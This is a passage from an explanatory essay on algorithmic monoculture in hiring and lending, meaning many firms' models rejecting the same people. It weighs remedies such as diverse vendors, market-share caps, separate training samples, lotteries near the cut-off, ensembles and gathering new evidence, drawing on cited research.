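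Checking for bias is more intrusive because it requires information about race, disability or other sensitive traits. The EU's July 2026 amendments let providers of high-risk systems use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must delete it afterwards and can't share it with other parties. A vendor could therefore use this permission to test its own model, but not to pool sensitive data with a rival and see whether both models reject the same disabled applicants.

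A supervisor might not need everyone's records, though. In a random sample of 1,000 people who applied to four positions through pymetrics, about 100 would have been recommended for none of them, compared with about 30 if the decisions had been independent. That difference is far too large to be chance. The supervisor could ask people for permission to link their results, although those with many rejections might be more willing to take part, which would exaggerate the problem. A sample that size could also easily miss a very small group that a model rejects everywhere.

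## Can decisions be made less alike?

If a supervisor finds that every bank refuses the same 200 good borrowers, those borrowers won't get loans unless at least one bank starts deciding differently. Banks choose their models for accuracy, but a bank can often change which people it misjudges without misjudging more of them.

*Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) explains that equally accurate models can work differently inside and reach different decisions about the same person. A developer chooses which records to train on, which facts to include and which random numbers to start from, and other choices might have produced an equally good model. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, by Black, Koepke and colleagues, says that equally good alternatives almost always exist, and *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites a proof that they are inevitable when data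 are finite.

Accuracy limits how much two models can differ. In a yes-or-no decision, they can disagree only when one of them is wrong, so two models that are 90% accurate can disagree about at most 20% of people. For two that are 98% accurate, the limit is 4%. Black, Raghavan and Barocas argue that, within that limit, more accurate models may disagree more, because developers often gain accuracy by making models more complex, and complex models are more sensitive to small changes in training. They suggest that this variety may be a "natural bulwark" against every lender refusing the same person. But models from different makers often make the same mistakes, so lenders can't count on getting useful variety by accident.

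### Would a different vendor be enough?

A bank that wants to differ from its rivals could buy from another vendor, but it would have to check that the new model makes different mistakes. Comparing only models of the same kind can hide how alike they are. Jo and colleagues trained 40 random forests, models that combine many decision trees, to predict people's incomes. As with OpenAI's language models, the forests' similarity showed only when the researchers added other kinds of model to the comparison. A bank comparing two vendors should therefore test their models alongside a wide range of others.

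The different model might also be worse. Suppose two banks share a model that wrongly refuses 10% of good borrowers, and one of them replaces it with a model that wrongly refuses 20%. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the share of good borrowers whom both banks refuse falls from 10% to 5.6%, but the share refused by at least one bank rises from 10% to 24.4%. A good borrower who has time for only one application and chooses the second bank now has a 20% chance of being refused, up from 10%.

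Hedden and Raghavan note that Creel and Hellman propose forcing some variety by making it illegal for one company, or one company's algorithm, to dominate a whole sector of hiring or lending. Suppose one vendor serves 60% of employers and four others serve 10% each. If someone applies to three employers at random, there is a 22% chance that all three use the same vendor. If a 30% cap left three vendors with 30% each and a fourth with 10%, the chance would fall to about 8%.

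However, capping each company's share might not make decisions less alike. Two vendors may build on the same foundation model, while one company, pymetrics, had 555 models that often disagreed about the same applicant. Capping each algorithm's share would address this more directly, but regulators would have to decide how similar two models must be to count as one.

### Can one set of data produce different models?

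A vendor could also give each client a different model. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen and colleagues ask whether a vendor with only one set of training data can produce several accurate models that rarely all misjudge the same person.

Their answer depends on where the mistakes come from. Chance affects training through the records the vendor happens to have and through the seed, which determines the training program's random choices. Suppose the electrician's result depends almost entirely on the seed, and one seed in ten produces a model that misjudges her. If the vendor trains five models on the same data with fresh seeds, they will almost never all be wrong about her. But if the data cause the mistake, new seeds won't help much, because every model learns from the same records.

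The method therefore needs a stable training program. If the vendor kept the seed but collected new data, the prediction about any given person should hardly ever change. Let c be the largest chance that it does change, and let q be the chance that a single model misjudges the person. If q is below one half, the chance that all k models misjudge them is at most

(2q + √c)^k

This bound holds for all but a fraction √c of the datasets the vendor might have collected. If q is 10% and c is 1 in 10,000, the chance that five models all fail the electrician is at most 0.04% for at least 99% of datasets. Even if all five always failed her on the remaining 1%, her overall risk would be about 1%, compared with 10% if every bank used the same model.

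Those conditions are hard to meet. If c were 1 in 100, up to 10% of datasets would fall outside the guarantee, so it would be no better than using one model. Training programs with a small c also need a lot of data. And the guarantee leaves out people whom a single model misjudges at least half the time, though they most need a different decision.

If a vendor has enough data, Cohen and colleagues recommend the simpler approach of training each model on its own separate sample. With q at 10%, five such models would all fail the electrician only once in 100,000 times. They also show that splitting a limited dataset in half can be worthwhile, even though each model then learns from less. Their proof assumes that at least one of the rules the models could learn gets every case right. That assumption fails in lending, because one person may repay while another with an identical file defaults.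 Without it, if two models each misjudge 10% of people on average, the share misjudged by both could be anywhere from 1% to 10%.

Neither approach can supply information that nobody collected. In the earlier example of a group that makes up one in a thousand people, a sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of missing the group entirely. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 records, and reducing it to 0.1% takes about 6,900.

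A shared foundation model can cause similar trouble. Suppose one foundation model in ten has a flaw that makes every product built on it refuse the electrician. If five vendors choose their foundation models independently, the chance that all five products have such a flaw is 1 in 100,000. If they share one, the chance is 1 in 10, however much they vary the rest of the training.

### Ten applicants near the cut-off

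Firms could use the same model and still reach different decisions by deciding some close cases at random. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, propose lotteries for resources such as jobs and medical treatment when there isn't enough for everyone with a good claim.

Suppose three employers share a screening model. Each has chosen its clear favourites and has five interviews left for the same ten borderline applicants. The model gives the strongest of the ten a 59% chance of being suitable, the next 57%, and so on down to 41%. We'll assume these estimates are right. With a fixed cut-off of 50%, all three employers interview the top five. If they use independent lotteries instead, each draws five of the ten names at random.

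| | Fixed cut-off | Independent lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Average interviews for each of the top five | 3 | 1.5 |
| Average interviews for each of the bottom five | 0 | 1.5 |
| Chance that one of the top five gets no interview | 0% | 12.5% |
| Chance that one of the bottom five gets no interview | 100% | 12.5% |
| Suitable people among each employer's five, on average | 2.75 | 2.5 |
| Different suitable people interviewed by any employer, on average | 2.75 | 4.4 |

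The bottom five gain interviews from the top five, who lose half of theirs on average and may get none. Each employer's selection also becomes slightly less accurate. If an employer also interviews 15 favourites, 80% of whom are suitable, the share of suitable people among all its interviewees falls from about 74% to 72.5%. But the three employers together meet many more suitable people, because they no longer all interview the same five. If each has one job to fill, they will still hire at most three of the ten.

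Jain and colleagues would give stronger applicants better odds. If the odds in each draw were proportional to the model's estimates, the top applicant would have about a 56% chance of an interview with each employer and about an 8% chance of getting no interviews. For the bottom applicant, those chances would be about 43% and 18%.

In the paper's simulations, each decision-maker could accept a quarter of applicants. With three or more decision-makers, the best lotteries of this kind reduced systemic exclusion by more than 20%, while the expected success rate of the people chosen fell by about two percentage points.

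Jain and colleagues also used Swiss records from 2003 to simulate a job-support programme with room for a quarter of unemployed people. It was meant for those who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. When models picked the people at highest risk, about 63% of the places went to people in that group. For every 1,000 people, the lottery gave 125 places to those ranked highest and drew names for another 125 from the next 250. This lowered the share of places going to the intended group by only 0.8 percentage points.

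Anyone ranked below 375 still had no chance, though, so a lottery for borderline applicants won't help the electrician if the model ranks her well below the cut-off. Jain and colleagues tried two other designs that can give places to people further down the list. In one, they trained 11 versions of a model on different parts of the data, gave places to the people whom every version chose, and held a lottery among those whom only some versions chose. With random forests, this lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, compared with 0.6 for a lottery of the same size near the cut-off.

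The other design held a lottery among people with unusual records, who might include someone with an uneven income. It used only the few places that such people would have won anyway and shared them among a fifth of all applicants. On the paper's figures, each person in the draw had about a 1% to 4% chance of a place.

### Are lotteries arbitrary?

A rejected applicant may find it insulting to lose a job in a lottery. Black, Raghavan and Barocas distinguish random choices from arbitrary ones. An employer that adopts a lottery deliberately leaves the decision to chance, while one that never asks whether an equally good model would have chosen someone else makes an arbitrary choice without noticing.

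Hedden and Raghavan's doubt about giving weaker candidates a chance is reasonable if the model can tell who is strongest. In the example with ten applicants, the first is clearly a better prospect than the last, so treating them equally makes a worse hire more likely. But the model may not be accurate enough to separate the fifth applicant from the sixth. Their order is then partly luck too, and if every firm uses the same cut-off, the same applicants gain or lose by that luck everywhere.

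Jain and colleagues rule out lotteries in criminal justice, where a court should judge each defendant on the evidence and not in comparison with others. They also limit lotteries to people with similar claims, partly because of an objection that a patient almost certain to benefit from a treatment shouldn't lose it to one who almost certainly won't benefit.

Lotteries also work less well for loans than for interviews. Suppose five banks each give a borderline borrower a 50% chance of a loan. A borrower who applies to all five has a 97% chance of getting one, whether or not they will repay it. This is almost the same as lowering the cut-off for everyone willing to keep applying. Interviews are different because each employer has a limited number to give.

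The draws have to be independent across firms as well. If a vendor drew one random number for each applicant and stored it, as pymetrics stores game results, an unlucky applicant would lose at every firm. Each firm would also need to limit applicants to one draw each, or people could reapply until they won.

### What if firms pool their models?

Another option is an ensemble, which combines several models into one. If the models make different mistakes, averaging their scores cancels out some of those mistakes. In Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulations, a pooled model chose slightly better people than separate models did. Each firm's estimate of a candidate had a typical error of 0.5. Averaging 25 independent estimates would reduce that to 0.1, but if the errors had a correlation of 0.5, no amount of averaging could reduce it below about 0.35.

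Pooling models probably makes decisions more accurate, but an ensemble that everyone uses is a monoculture again, so its remaining mistakes are harder to escape. Suppose only one of five banks has a model that would accept the electrician. She can get her loan from that bank if each bank uses its own model, but every bank refuses her if they all follow the majority of the five models.

This can happen even when banks don't share an ensemble. Cohen and colleagues note that other researchers recommend combining models within a firm so that a person's result depends less on luck in training. But this can also make different banks' decisions more alike. Suppose that 40% of the equally accurate models that could be trained on the available data would accept the electrician. If five banks each use one such model, chosen independently, the chance that all five refuse her is about 8%. If each bank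 instead trains 101 models and follows the majority, the chance is about 90%.

Pooling may also be too expensive to do well. Hedden and Raghavan imagine one firm that gives candidates a personality test and another that collects information from their social media. A central developer might not think both worthwhile, and the shared model would then lack some of the information that separate firms would have had.

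### Looking at something new

The remedies so far mostly reuse the same evidence about a person, but a bank that asks the electrician for her order book learns something her credit file doesn't contain.

Suppose a shared model refuses 100 people with uneven incomes, half of whom would repay. Suppose 80% of those who would repay have a full order book, compared with 5% of the rest. A bank that lends to everyone with a full order book would make 40 good loans and two or three bad ones. A lottery for the same number of loans would produce about 21 of each. Another model that read only the credit file might do no better than the lottery if nothing in the file separates the two groups.

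Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to encourage firms to make less similar decisions, because a firm can profit by finding good applicants whom everyone else overlooks. But collecting documents and paying someone to read them may cost more than a small loan earns. Relying on documents also favours applicants who keep good records, and a self-employed person who has just started out may have no order book to show. The law sometimes gives people a right to human review, but the reviewer needs new evidence as well as the power to overrule the score.

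Repeating the same kind of measurement can also help. An applicant who played the pymetrics games while ill could get a different result by playing again for the next employer, instead of waiting up to 330 days. This would help after an unlucky session, but not if the model consistently scores the applicant's way of playing too low.

### Which remedies has anyone tried?

Some of these methods are in everyday use, but mostly for other purposes. The lotteries that Jain and colleagues cite, for example, dealt with shortages at particular institutions and weren't meant to give people rejected by one firm a better chance at another.

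| Remedy | Use in practice | Still only theory, simulation or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | Vendors such as pymetrics build models for individual clients | Choosing models so that their mistakes overlap less |
| Limits on a vendor's share | No known example in hiring or lending | The whole idea |
| Fresh seeds or separate samples for each client | Developers use both methods in training, for other reasons | The guarantee that firms' models will rarely all fail the same person |
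| Lotteries | Some public schools, medical schools and COVID-19 treatments | Independent lotteries at several firms that share a model |
| Ensembles | Common inside a single model, such as a random forest | One ensemble that pools competing firms' models |
| New evidence | Some lenders read extra documents | Its effect on how many people every firm refuses |

A hiring vendor could cheaply test one of these remedies by letting a random half of rejected applicants play its games again when they next apply, while reusing the old results for the other half. If the vendor then recommended more applicants from the first group than from the second, and they did as well at interview as other recommended applicants, reusing old results had been screening out people whom employers wanted.
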